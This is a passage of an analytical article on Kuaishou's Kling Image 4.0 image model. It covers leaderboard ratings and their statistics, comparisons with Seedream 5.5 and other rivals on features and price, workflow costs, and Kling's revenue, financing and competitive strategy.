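| 90 | Kling Image 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 915 ± 7 | 4,279 | $28.00 |

If the top five were still the same in November and Muse Image had kept its rating, sixth place would put Kling between 1112 and 1148. This is a rough estimate, because newer models such as Nano Banana 2.1 have since appeared and ratings shift as votes come in. Even the lower figure would be almost 200 points above Kling Image 3.0 Omni, a large improvement in nine months.

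Kling also claims a leading position in image editing but doesn't give a rank. On Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* from the same period, its best model, Kling Image 3.0, ranked 45th out of 79, so a place near the top would be a big advance there too.

### How blind votes become ratings

In each blind vote, someone chooses between two models' pictures for the same prompt. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, voters must spend a minimum time with each picture, and they get short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. A hint about text, for example, makes voters more likely to notice a misspelt headline.

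The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of pairings that A wins is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a 30-point lead, the exponent is −30/400 = −0.075. Since 10^−0.075 is about 0.84, E is 1/1.84, or about 54%. The model with the higher rating would still lose 46 of every 100 pairings. The September ratings give these expected results:

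| Pairing | Lead | Expected wins for the first model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Flare | 6 | 51% |
| Nano Banana 2 and Muse Image | 12 | 52% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Muse Image | 83 | 62% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 280 | 83% |

If Image 4.0 does have a rating between 1112 and 1148, it should beat Kling Image 3.0 Omni in 76% to 79% of pairings.

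In chess, the Elo system updates each player's rating after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Artificial Analysis instead fits all the votes at once with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each image generator a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is s_A/(s_A + s_B). A computer looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to the Elo scale:

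R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + constant

Substituting this into the probability gives the Elo formula above. The two methods produce slightly different numbers. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind a similar leaderboard for chatbots, renamed its "Elo rating" column "Arena score" to avoid confusing the two.

Bradley–Terry can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points ahead of C and win 69% of their pairings. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A is better at posters and C is better at portraits, the actual result will depend on the prompts.

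Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting the rating of one model, FLUX.2 [dev], to 1000.

### How certain is a rank?

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model that is evenly matched with its opponents, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin ≈ 680 ÷ √(number of votes)

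This gives about 22 points for 1,000 votes and 10 points for 5,000. Published margins can be wider, because Artificial Analysis also allows for uncertainty in the other models' ratings.

In September, only 13 points separated seventh place from twelfth, and the margins of error overlapped. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Image a plausible range of seventh to tenth. Image 4.0's sixth place may be similarly uncertain, especially if the model had few votes at launch.

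The third place for UI/UX design is probably less certain. Artificial Analysis samples prompts evenly across ten use cases, so a model with 5,000 votes would have about 500 for UI/UX design, with a margin of error of around 30 points. In September, the top three models overall were 24 points apart. 杨 also reports especially good results for e-commerce design, but gives no rank for it.

Early leaderboard ranks can change. Soon after Nano Banana 2's release, *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported that the model trailed the older Nano Banana Pro by 17 points on Artificial Analysis' editing leaderboard. By September, it led by nine points. On Arena, a rival leaderboard, Nano Banana 2's first editing score was based on about 3,000 votes, compared with about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

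The choice of voters and prompts can have an even larger effect. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* describes a ranking that began with more than 45,000 votes from the public. Artificial Analysis now screens its evaluators and has written new prompts. In June, when the public still voted, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* had GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 tied at 1265 points. In September, GPT Image 1.5 had 1105 points and HiDream had 1020, which corresponds to a 62% win rate for OpenAI's model. HiDream had fallen from third place to 28th, only partly because new models had been released.

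Ratings from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly. GPT Image 2's rating fell from 1339 to 1171 over the same months, but nothing suggests that its pictures got worse.

Arena's ranking is a partial check on Kling's claim. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the ranking for 23–29 November in 11th place with 1296 points, the highest position of any Chinese image model. Image 4.0 was therefore either below 11th place or not listed. It may well have been missing, since Arena adds models only after they have enough votes.

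The two leaderboards also show different sizes of improvement. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which would mean winning 61% of pairings against it. On Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard, the gap was 45 points, which would mean winning 56%. Both groups of voters preferred the new model, so a rank on one leaderboard is good evidence of a model's general quality but weak evidence of its exact place among competitors.

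### What the votes leave untested

Artificial Analysis asks each model for one picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels. If a model can't produce anything that small, testers use its smallest size and shrink the result. The resolutions announced for Kling start at 2K, so testers may have shrunk its pictures. An 8K television frame has almost 32 times as many pixels as the pictures voters see. The ranking therefore doesn't measure Kling's 8K detail. Checking that requires enlarging the picture, as 毕 did with a portrait.

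Image sets are also untested, because the models return only one picture per prompt. Some prompts ask for storyboards or layouts with several panels, but all the panels are in the same picture, so a model can do well on them without being able to keep a character's face the same across ten separate files.

The test covers text, including long passages and small print. But if 2,000 characters filled a 1024 × 1024 picture, with the line spacing assumed earlier, each character would be only about 19 pixels wide, which is enough for English letters but too little for many complex Chinese characters. All the prompts are in English, so we also can't learn much from the ranking about how well Kling follows Chinese instructions.

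The text-to-image votes don't cover reference images either. Artificial Analysis is planning a separate benchmark for creating new pictures from references. The editing leaderboard tests whether a model can change part of a picture and leave the rest alone, which is closer to correcting a poster than to creating a new picture. Neither leaderboard tests Kling's font library, its separate layers or its very tall product pages.

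Artificial Analysis regularly removes prompts for which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This is sensible because such prompts are little help in judging which model is better, but it may make the models look more different than they would on a customer's ordinary requests, where several might do equally well.

### The astronaut test against Seedream 5.5

ByteDance released Seedream 5.5 eight days before Image 4.0. 陈 tested it with the astronaut prompt on which Kling had put the flag badge on the wrong arm, and Seedream did better in some respects but not others.

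| Instruction | Kling Image 4.0 | Seedream 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pouch in the right hand | followed | followed |
| Writing on the pouch | followed | followed |
| Chinese flag on the left arm | on the right arm | followed |
| Helmet visor raised | out of place | no fault reported |
| Strong side light on the face | followed | missed |
| Round window | followed | oval |
| Three floating drops of water | too many | too many |
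| Golden band of light around the Earth | missed | missed |

Each model followed four of the eight instructions, if Seedream's visor was correct. 陈 still gave Seedream a small lead because its astronaut had a more realistic face and drank more naturally. Kling's astronaut had a face that looked AI-generated and held the pouch awkwardly to show it to the viewer. The visor also looked too much like plastic.

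Which picture is better depends on how much the viewer values realism. An advertiser who needs a believable person would probably choose Seedream's. A film crew planning the lighting might prefer Kling's because it shows the intended side light, and they wouldn't care much about the face.

One prompt can show a mistake, such as Seedream's oval window, but not how often the model makes it. Kling might get the badge right on a second attempt.

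One prompt also cannot establish which model is better overall, because even if two models were equally good, one would still win a single comparison. To detect a real advantage of 54% to 46%, a tester would need several hundred comparisons. With about 520, the margin of error is roughly as small as the advantage.

The choice of prompt matters too. The astronaut prompt tests realism and attention to detail, but hardly tests layout, long text or product photography. A fairer comparison would use perhaps 20 prompts for each kind of work, with several pictures per prompt and judges who didn't know which model made each one.

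### The main rivals

Seedream 5.5 is Kling's closest rival in China, since ByteDance also combines image and video tools on its platforms. According to 凤凰网科技's *字节发布Seedream 5.5图像模型* (2026), users can edit the same picture up to 100 times without changing any pixels outside the edited area. In ByteDance's demonstration, the model could still change small objects such as a ring or glasses after 100 rounds of edits to clothes, accessories and items on a table.

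Small losses add up over 100 edits. If each edit preserved 99% of the remaining fine detail, only about 37% would be left at the end (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Most posters need far fewer edits, but a client who keeps changing the price, slogan and background could easily reach ten, which would leave about 90%. 陈 writes that Kling has improved repeated editing as well, but no comparable figure for Image 4.0 is known.

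Seedream 5.5 can also generate pictures with transparent backgrounds. An ordinary digital picture stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. The RGBA format adds a fourth value, alpha, for how opaque the pixel is. When a designer places the object on a new background, the software combines them like this:

final colour = α × object colour + (1 − α) × background colour

A solid shoe has an alpha of 1, so it hides the background completely. The glass of a perfume bottle might have an alpha of 0.3, so 70% of the colour comes from whatever is behind it. If a model draws the bottle on a white background, white shows through the glass and remains there after the bottle is cut out. On a red web page, the glass would look milky. Native transparency should therefore save online shops a lot of work with glass, hair and smoke.

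钛媒体's *字节跳动发布豆包图像模型Seedream 5.5* also reports that Seedream 5.5 can output a design in layers, so Kling's separate text and image layers are not unique. Kling's launch material doesn't mention transparent backgrounds.

ByteDance reports that text breaks down severely in 0.4% of cases and slightly in 1.7%. 凤凰网科技 doesn't specify whether a case is a picture or a character. If it is a picture, about one in 48 has a text error, but if it is a character, a 400-character article would contain about eight errors. Kling has apparently published no error rate, so the two companies' promises about small print can't be compared.

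In the same evaluation, ByteDance found Seedream 5.5 ahead of GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Nano Banana 2.1 for realism and the structure of written characters. ByteDance was testing its own product, and Arena's voters placed the model only 11th. Both results could be right, because Arena's ranking combines many kinds of picture.

The two versions of OpenAI's current model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and GPT Image 2.5 Flare, were first and second on both of Artificial Analysis' September leaderboards. Sunburst's lead was too small to be meaningful for new pictures, but in editing it was 19 points, slightly more than the combined margins of error. Both cost about 21 cents per picture at the highest quality setting, so there is little reason to choose Flare for editing unless it is faster or suits a particular style better.

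Google's Nano Banana 2 costs about a third as much. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared it with OpenAI's model in four tests, from simple generation to combining several reference images, and neither won all four. Kling claims to have overtaken the newer Nano Banana 2.1, but that version's rating and price are less clear.

Meta's Muse Image is the cheapest of the leading models, at one cent per picture. In September it ranked seventh for new pictures, 12 points behind Nano Banana 2, and sixth for editing, nine points ahead of it. If Kling has overtaken Muse Image by a small margin, many customers would notice the difference in price more than the difference in quality.

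Alibaba's Qwen-Image family includes paid models and one with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The paid Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro scored highest of Alibaba's models for generating new pictures, 53 points ahead of the open Qwen-Image-2.1. Their editing scores were nearly equal, at 1074 and 1076. 陈 reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 can also generate and edit pictures with transparent backgrounds.

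Qwen-Image-2.1 had the highest text-to-image rating of any open model in September. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is expected to beat it in about 72% of head-to-head comparisons. A company might still choose Qwen-Image-2.1 so that it can keep unreleased product photographs on its own machines or retrain the model on its own designs. The company would need suitable hardware and should check the licence before using the pictures commercially.

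Kling, Seedream 5.5 and Qwen-Image-2.1 differ clearly in the features customers are most likely to compare:

| | Kling Image 4.0 | Seedream 5.5 | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest native output | 8K | 4K | unconfirmed |
| Images per request | up to 10 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Transparent backgrounds | not announced | yes | yes |
| Open weights | none announced | none announced | yes |
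| Price per image | unconfirmed | about 0.28 yuan for a 2K edit | cost of running it |

A feature listed as "unconfirmed" may still be available. Limits on image size and number change often, so customers should check the current API documents, including those for the OpenAI, Google and Meta models.

### What a picture costs

Kling AI announced API access on launch day, but no API price or credit cost for Image 4.0 has been found at 2K, 4K or 8K. The closest available price is for Kling Image 3.0 Omni, which cost 2.8 cents per 1024 × 1024 image.

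Larger pictures usually cost more. 郑's *Seedream 5.0 Pro来了* lists two prices for ByteDance's July model: 0.3 yuan for a picture of up to 2.36 million pixels and 0.6 yuan for a larger one. A 2048 × 2048 picture therefore costs twice as much as a 1024 × 1024 one but has four times as many pixels.

If Kling scaled its old price by the number of pixels, an 8K television frame would cost about 89 cents and a set of ten almost $9. The real price may be much lower, but a studio should find out before planning a large job, particularly if it expects to discard many drafts.

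Seedream 5.5 costs about 0.28 yuan (4 US cents) to edit a square 2K picture. ByteDance charges for the uploaded picture and the result, but not for text. 凤凰网科技 describes this as 60% cheaper than Seedream 5.0 Pro, although it is about 53% below the July price of 0.6 yuan. The new model is also almost 40% faster.

Among the top seven models in September, the most expensive cost 21 times as much as the cheapest. Generating 100,000 catalogue pictures would cost about $21,000 with GPT Image 2.5 and $1,000 with Muse Image. Voters would be expected to prefer Sunburst's picture to Muse Image's in 62% of pairings, so a shop would have to decide whether that advantage was worth the extra $20,000.

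The price per request also leaves out rejected pictures and the time spent checking them. A more useful figure is:

cost per accepted picture = (price + cost of checking) ÷ share accepted

If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends 20 seconds on each picture, that adds about 17 cents per picture. Each accepted picture would then cost about 47 cents with Sunburst if the employee accepts 80% of its pictures, and about 29 cents with Muse Image if the employee accepts 60%. Muse Image would remain cheaper unless the employee accepted fewer than about 37% of its pictures.

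These acceptance rates are invented, but a shop can measure its own with a few hundred requests. For a single advertising poster, the image price hardly matters, because if checking and corrections take an hour, even 20 attempts with Sunburst cost much less than the designer's time.

### Which buyers should care about each difference?

Kling's 8K output matters most to buyers who make large prints for close viewing or crop heavily. An agency that already has a good upscaler should compare an enlarged picture from a cheaper model with Kling's 8K version before paying extra.

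The ten-image sets are most useful for storyboards and early campaign ideas. UI/UX designers have a reason to try Kling if it keeps its third-place ranking, but it only produces a picture of an app, so someone still has to rebuild the buttons and menus in design software or code.

Online shops may get more from transparent backgrounds than from 8K, because they often place the same product in several layouts. Seedream 5.5 and Qwen-Image-2.1 suit this work. If a shop generates thousands of simple product scenes, Muse Image and MAI-Image-2.6 are also worth testing on price. A business that can't send its pictures to an outside company should start with an open model.

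Customers can combine several generators. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a comparison by 13 production professionals at Everypixel, who preferred different models for different stages, such as FLUX.2 Klein for quick exploration, Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing and GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work. The comparison predates Image 4.0, and Everypixel has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells image generation. Even so, a studio could usefully apply the advice by sketching 50 ideas with a one-cent model, letting the client choose one, and paying for Kling's 8K output only when the final picture will hang on a wall.

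## Where does it fit in the Kling product line and business?

Kuaishou used to develop its image generator, Kolors (可图), as a separate product from Kling, the video generator it released in June 2024. 陈 describes Kling as the first realistic video generator of its type that the general public could try, a year ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 1.0. In February 2026, Kuaishou dropped Kolors as a separate model and built image generation into the Kling 3.0 series.

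According to Kuaishou's (2026) first-quarter results, that series could take in and produce text, images, audio and video. Clips lasted up to 15 seconds and came with sound. Kling added native 4K video on 23 April. In an endorsement published by Kling AI (2026), the production company Wonder Studios complains that upscalers tend to alter characters. Kling chose which endorsements to publish, but this reason for using native 4K is plausible. If an actor's face changes slightly in every enlarged shot, someone has to correct it, so native 4K can help with consistency as well as sharpness.

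In the second quarter, Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 Turbo, which is faster and cheaper. In its results for that quarter, the company also lists tools that let AI agents order Kling content in batches (Kuaishou, 2026).

Kling 4.0, the video model, came out on 15 October and doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds. 格隆汇's *可灵AI上线Kling 4.0* (2026) mentions prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, 4K output, a 21:9 widescreen format and 10-bit HDR (high dynamic range, a wider span of brightness). Ordinary 8-bit video has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, and 10-bit has 1,024, so a sunset sky shows fewer bands. 数字生命卡兹克's hands-on test, *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了* (2026), reports that the 10-bit 4K option wasn't yet available on launch day.

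The most important change for an image model is that Kling 4.0 accepts up to ten keyframes, each fixing what the clip shows at a particular moment. Users could previously set only the first and last frames. 钛媒体 reported the change in *可灵AI全新Kling 4.0开启内测，4.0 Flash已开放体验* (2026), when a closed test began in September. Kling released the API version on 21 October, according to 温's *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (2026), and Image 4.0 followed four weeks later.

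### What changed between Image 3.0 and Image 4.0

Image 3.0 was already a versatile editor. In its guide, Kling AI uses it to combine up to ten reference pictures, transfer the style of one picture to another and change objects in response to instructions such as "Make the cat smaller". A long section for filmmakers includes prompts that turn one picture of a character into front, side and back views, or change the camera angle, shot size, expression or lighting. Another example converts a photograph into an overhead view that marks where the photographer stood, which could help a crew decide where to put a camera.

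| | Image 3.0 series | Image 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest native picture | 4K, in the Omni version | 8K |
| Image sets | up to nine, in the Omni version | up to ten |
| Reference images | up to ten | accepted, limit unconfirmed |
| Lettering | described in the prompt | preset fonts or an uploaded example |
| Place on Artificial Analysis | 90th in September (Omni) | sixth, according to Kling |

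Most of the additions help with finished designs, such as posters and product pages. For video, 8K is useful mainly for cropping, because Kling 4.0 stops at 4K. Laguilles reports Kling's claim that people in group portraits now differ more in their faces, builds, ages and poses. This less prominent change may matter more for video, because a crowd of people who all look related would spoil a film scene at any resolution.

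It is unclear whether Image 4.0 and the Kling 4.0 video model share any neural networks. The first Kling video model used diffusion, whereas Kling describes Image 4.0 as autoregressive. The two 4.0 models may therefore be connected mainly through the platform, with finished images passing from one to the other.

### Why make pictures before video?

A video needs a cast, costumes, a set and a composition before anything moves. 陈 points out that creators can settle these choices in still images, then use the images as visual anchors for the clip. With a picture of the heroine, for example, the video model doesn't have to generate her face and coat from scratch for every clip.

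Stills are also much cheaper than video. In 数字生命卡兹克's test, a 30-second clip cost 450 credits at 1080p, or about 16 yuan at the membership price, and about 9 yuan at 720p. A Kling Image 3.0 Omni picture costs 2.8 US cents (about 0.19 yuan) through the API, so the 1080p clip costs as much as about 84 of those pictures. Image 4.0 pictures may be priced differently.

Making stills first is worthwhile if it leads to fewer rejected clips:

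cost per usable clip = cost of the stills + (price of a clip ÷ share of clips that are usable)

As an invented example, suppose one in five clips generated from text alone is usable. Each usable clip costs 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 yuan. If 30 stills raise the share to one in two, the cost falls to 30 × 0.19 + 16 ÷ 0.5, or about 38 yuan. Even a rise from 20% to 22% would cover the price of the stills, but not the time spent making and checking them. 数字生命卡兹克 likewise recommends judging a video model by both the price of a clip and the number of attempts it takes to get a good one.

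A still image doesn't determine everything that happens in a video made from it. For example, a picture of a figure skater in mid-air doesn't show how she lands. The video model may also lose detail from the picture. Cao Han, an animation director whom Kling AI quotes, found that some models accepted highly detailed pictures but produced clips with weaker facial features and fabric textures. Cao thought Kling preserved these details better.

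### From a brief to a finished clip

Suppose a kettle maker wants a 30-second commercial in which a woman makes tea on a rainy morning. The table shows how its agency could use Kling and how much of each step Kuaishou has documented.

| Step | What the agency does | Documented by Kling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | pastes the script and product details into the prompt | yes |
| Cast and product | makes front, side and back views of the woman and the kettle | yes, for Image 3.0 |
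| Image set | generates ten storyboard frames | yes, for Image 4.0 |
| Corrections | fixes a wrong handle or changes an angle | yes |
| Keyframes | chooses frames, orders them and adds them to the video model | partly |
| Draft | tries the movement in Kling 4.0 Flash, a cheaper version | the model is, but drafting is a tester's advice |
| Final clip | generates the commercial and edits any faults | yes |

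The link between image sets and keyframes is the least clear. Laguilles reports that Kling presents its image sets as a starting point for video, and a set can have up to ten images, just as a clip can have up to ten keyframes. But it isn't clear whether users can send a whole set to the video model in one action, or whether Image 4.0 can plan the images as moments in a single continuous shot.

A good storyboard may not work as a series of keyframes, because its frames often show separate shots, such as the rainy window followed by a close-up of the spout. If both are keyframes in one continuous take, the camera has to travel across the kitchen between them. With ten keyframes spread evenly over 30 seconds, it has only about 3.3 seconds for each move. The agency may get better results by using two or three keyframes per clip and joining the clips.

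Small inconsistencies also matter more in video. If a face changes slightly between storyboard frames, as it did in Leiphone's test, a video model given those frames may gradually turn one face into the other.

The published tests found so far cover only parts of this process, and none takes a set of Image 4.0 pictures all the way to a finished Kling 4.0 clip. A month before Image 4.0 came out, the tester 数字生命卡兹克 gave Kling 4.0 four prepared pictures as keyframes and praised the transitions between them. For a fight in a lift, the tester instead uploaded two reference pictures, which guide how things look but don't fix when they appear.

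A 20-second draft in Flash at 720p would cost the agency 120 credits, or about 4 yuan at the same membership rate. If the final clip has a small fault, the agency can correct that part without regenerating the whole clip, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Kling's platform also has a timeline for combining materials and a canvas where users can lay out pictures and clips and connect the steps between them.

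### How much money does Kling make?

Kuaishou's documents show that Kling grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. Kuaishou's earlier filing gives the figure for the second quarter of 2025, and The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months* gives the third-quarter figure.

| Quarter | Kling revenue | Growth on the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | over 250 million yuan | not given |
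| Q3 2025 | over 300 million yuan | not given |
| Q1 2026 | over 650 million yuan | more than 300% |
| Q2 2026 | over 850 million yuan | more than 200% |

Growth may have slowed earlier than the table suggests. Kuaishou puts Kling's annualised revenue run rate for March, usually calculated as one month's revenue times twelve, at about $500 million. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is 3.4 billion yuan a year, or 850 million a quarter. TechNode reports that revenue rose 30% from the first quarter to the second, but by this estimate Kling had reached the second quarter's pace by March. The estimate depends on the exchange rate and on how Kuaishou defines the run rate.

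Kling is still a small part of Kuaishou. Its second-quarter revenue was about 2.4% of the group's 35.5 billion yuan.

According to 陈, about 60% of Kling's first-quarter revenue came from the API and 40% from subscriptions, and very large customers accounted for more than 80% of the API revenue. Those customers therefore provided at least 48% of Kling's total revenue (0.6 × 0.8), or roughly 310 million yuan. Kuaishou's results confirm the total for the quarter but don't include this breakdown.

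API revenue from three very large overseas customers had already fallen in April as competition increased. Image 4.0 could help reduce this risk by attracting online shops, designers and other customers who rarely need video.

About 80% of Kling's first-quarter revenue came from outside China, according to 陈. In the second quarter, the United States was the largest overseas market, with 32% of overseas revenue, followed by Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. Image 4.0 officially supports text in the languages of the first four but not in German, so this technical gap also matters commercially.

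Kuaishou doesn't report image and video revenue separately, and it sells both through the same memberships, credits and pay-per-use API. At the old price, Kling would have to sell roughly 450 million images to earn 85 million yuan a quarter, a tenth of second-quarter revenue. That is about as many images as Kling's users had made in total by July 2025. Images would need enormous sales at such prices to rival video revenue, though higher prices for 8K would lower the number needed.

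### How far behind is Kling in video?

陈 cites a third-party estimate that Seedance accounted for more than 80% of the computing used for text-to-video generation in May 2026, and Kling for about 14%. The article doesn't name the source, and Kuaishou's first- and second-quarter results contain no comparable figure. Computing use also isn't the same as revenue or customers. A model that needs twice as much computing per clip as another will have twice its share for the same number of clips.

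The app research company Sensor Tower ranked Kling first in the world by revenue among image and video generation apps in the first quarter. App revenue excludes most of the API business, so Kling could still trail Seedance overall.

Kling 3.0 Pro led Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking in late February with 1240 points. By mid-November, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 were in front, and Kling 3.0 had dropped out of the top 20. Artificial Analysis hadn't yet rated Kling 4.0, so its ranking doesn't show whether Kuaishou has caught up.

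### The third quarter

Kuaishou published its third-quarter results two days after Image 4.0 came out. Group revenue fell 11.1% to 31.6 billion yuan, and the company made a net loss of 960 million yuan, compared with a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. The shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026).

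No third-quarter revenue figure for Kling has been found. In the earnings call, the chief executive, 程一笑 (Cheng Yixiao), described Kling's new models, film partnerships and awards but gave no revenue figure (ITBear科技资讯, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿*, 2026). *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (象先志, 2026), a critical column published by the technology site DoNews, cites a broker's forecast of about 850 million yuan, nearly three times as much as a year earlier but the same as in the second quarter.

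Cheng reported that Kling's receipts rose after the full launch of Kling 4.0, as both the number of users and the revenue per paying user increased (罗 (2026), in *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). The launch came after the quarter ended, so the rise in receipts doesn't contradict the forecast. The rise also came too early to reflect much use of Image 4.0. The fourth-quarter results should include about six weeks of sales from the image model, but outsiders will be able to see its effect only if Kuaishou reports those sales separately.

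Computing is the main expense. Kuaishou expects to invest 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from 11 billion in 2025, mostly in computing capacity for Kling and its other large models. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that most of this spending was in the first half and that Kling will now rely more on rented capacity. Renting spreads the cost over time. ByteDance plans to invest about 200 billion yuan a year, according to 象先志, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou.

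### Kling's separate financing

Kling now has its own outside shareholders. On 30 October, Kuaishou announced that investors had paid in 19.8 billion yuan ($2.91 billion). In July it had announced a maximum of 20.4 billion, but two funds from the Middle Eastern investor BlueFive withdrew before paying everything they had promised (徐 (2026), in *可灵AI198亿元融资落地*).

Kuaishou still controls Kling through its holding company, Lucky Labs, which has 66.68% of the shares and 52.45% of the votes, according to 李 (2026), in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*. Kling's chief executive, 盖坤 (Gai Kun), who took over on 30 September, owns 3.02% of the shares but has 23.72% of the votes through a special class of stock. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have small stakes. Alibaba owns 1.38% of Kling and also competes with it through Wan and Qwen-Image. The investors also include entertainment companies, which have an interest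 in cheaper film production, according to Jiang (2026), in *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*.

The round valued Kling at $18 billion, according to sources cited in *China's Kling AI nears US$3 billion round at US$18 billion valuation* (Jiang, 2026). That is about 36 times Kling's annualised March revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. 象先志 puts Kling's net loss for 2025 at about 1.9 billion yuan. The new money would cover ten years of losses at that rate, but costs have risen since.

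Jiang also reports that Kling aims to start the Hong Kong listing process within a year. Before that, it has to convince investors that it can grow without depending on a few large customers. It may also have to reassure them about its staff. 象先志 cites reports that 李晗 (Li Han), who was responsible for Kling's underlying models and algorithms, left in November after less than five months in the job.

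### Retreat from video or a complete workflow?

陈 sees Image 4.0 as a change of competitive strategy. On this view, Kuaishou can't quickly close the gap in video, so it is looking for customers in images, where each generation costs less and there are more uses. Falling revenue from large customers and the upcoming listing make this explanation plausible.

Kling presents the image model as part of a complete workflow, from the first picture to the finished film. Kuaishou had this aim before Seedance pulled ahead, although competition may have made it more urgent. Kuaishou wrote in its filing for the second quarter of 2025 that Kling should become a "one-stop creative engine". It then moved image generation into Kling in February 2026, when Kling 3.0 Pro led the video ranking. Kuaishou also still releases video models, and it launched Kling 4.0 only a month before Image 4.0.

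The two explanations are compatible, and 陈 also describes images as a way into video. But 陈 doubts that the workflow will be enough to win over ByteDance's customers. ByteDance also offers images and video on one platform, so someone who prefers Seedance has little reason to make images elsewhere. ByteDance also owns the apps where people watch the results, whereas Kling's overseas customers often post their clips on YouTube or Instagram. Kling earns money when customers make those clips but may get nothing when the clips attract viewers and advertising.

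Kling's usage records could show which explanation fits better. If most Image 4.0 customers are shops and designers who never make a video, Kuaishou has mainly found a second market. If many users turn their pictures into Kling videos and need fewer attempts to get a good one, the image-to-video workflow is working. A Hong Kong prospectus might reveal some of this, since it would normally give the five largest customers' share of revenue and may report images and video separately.

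Outsiders could test part of the workflow by making storyboards from the same 20 briefs with Image 4.0 and Seedream 5.5, using both sets as keyframes in Kling 4.0, and counting the usable clips from each set. If Image 4.0's pictures led to clearly more usable clips, filmmakers would have a good reason to do all their work on Kling. If Seedream's pictures worked just as well, the main advantage of staying on one platform would be convenience.
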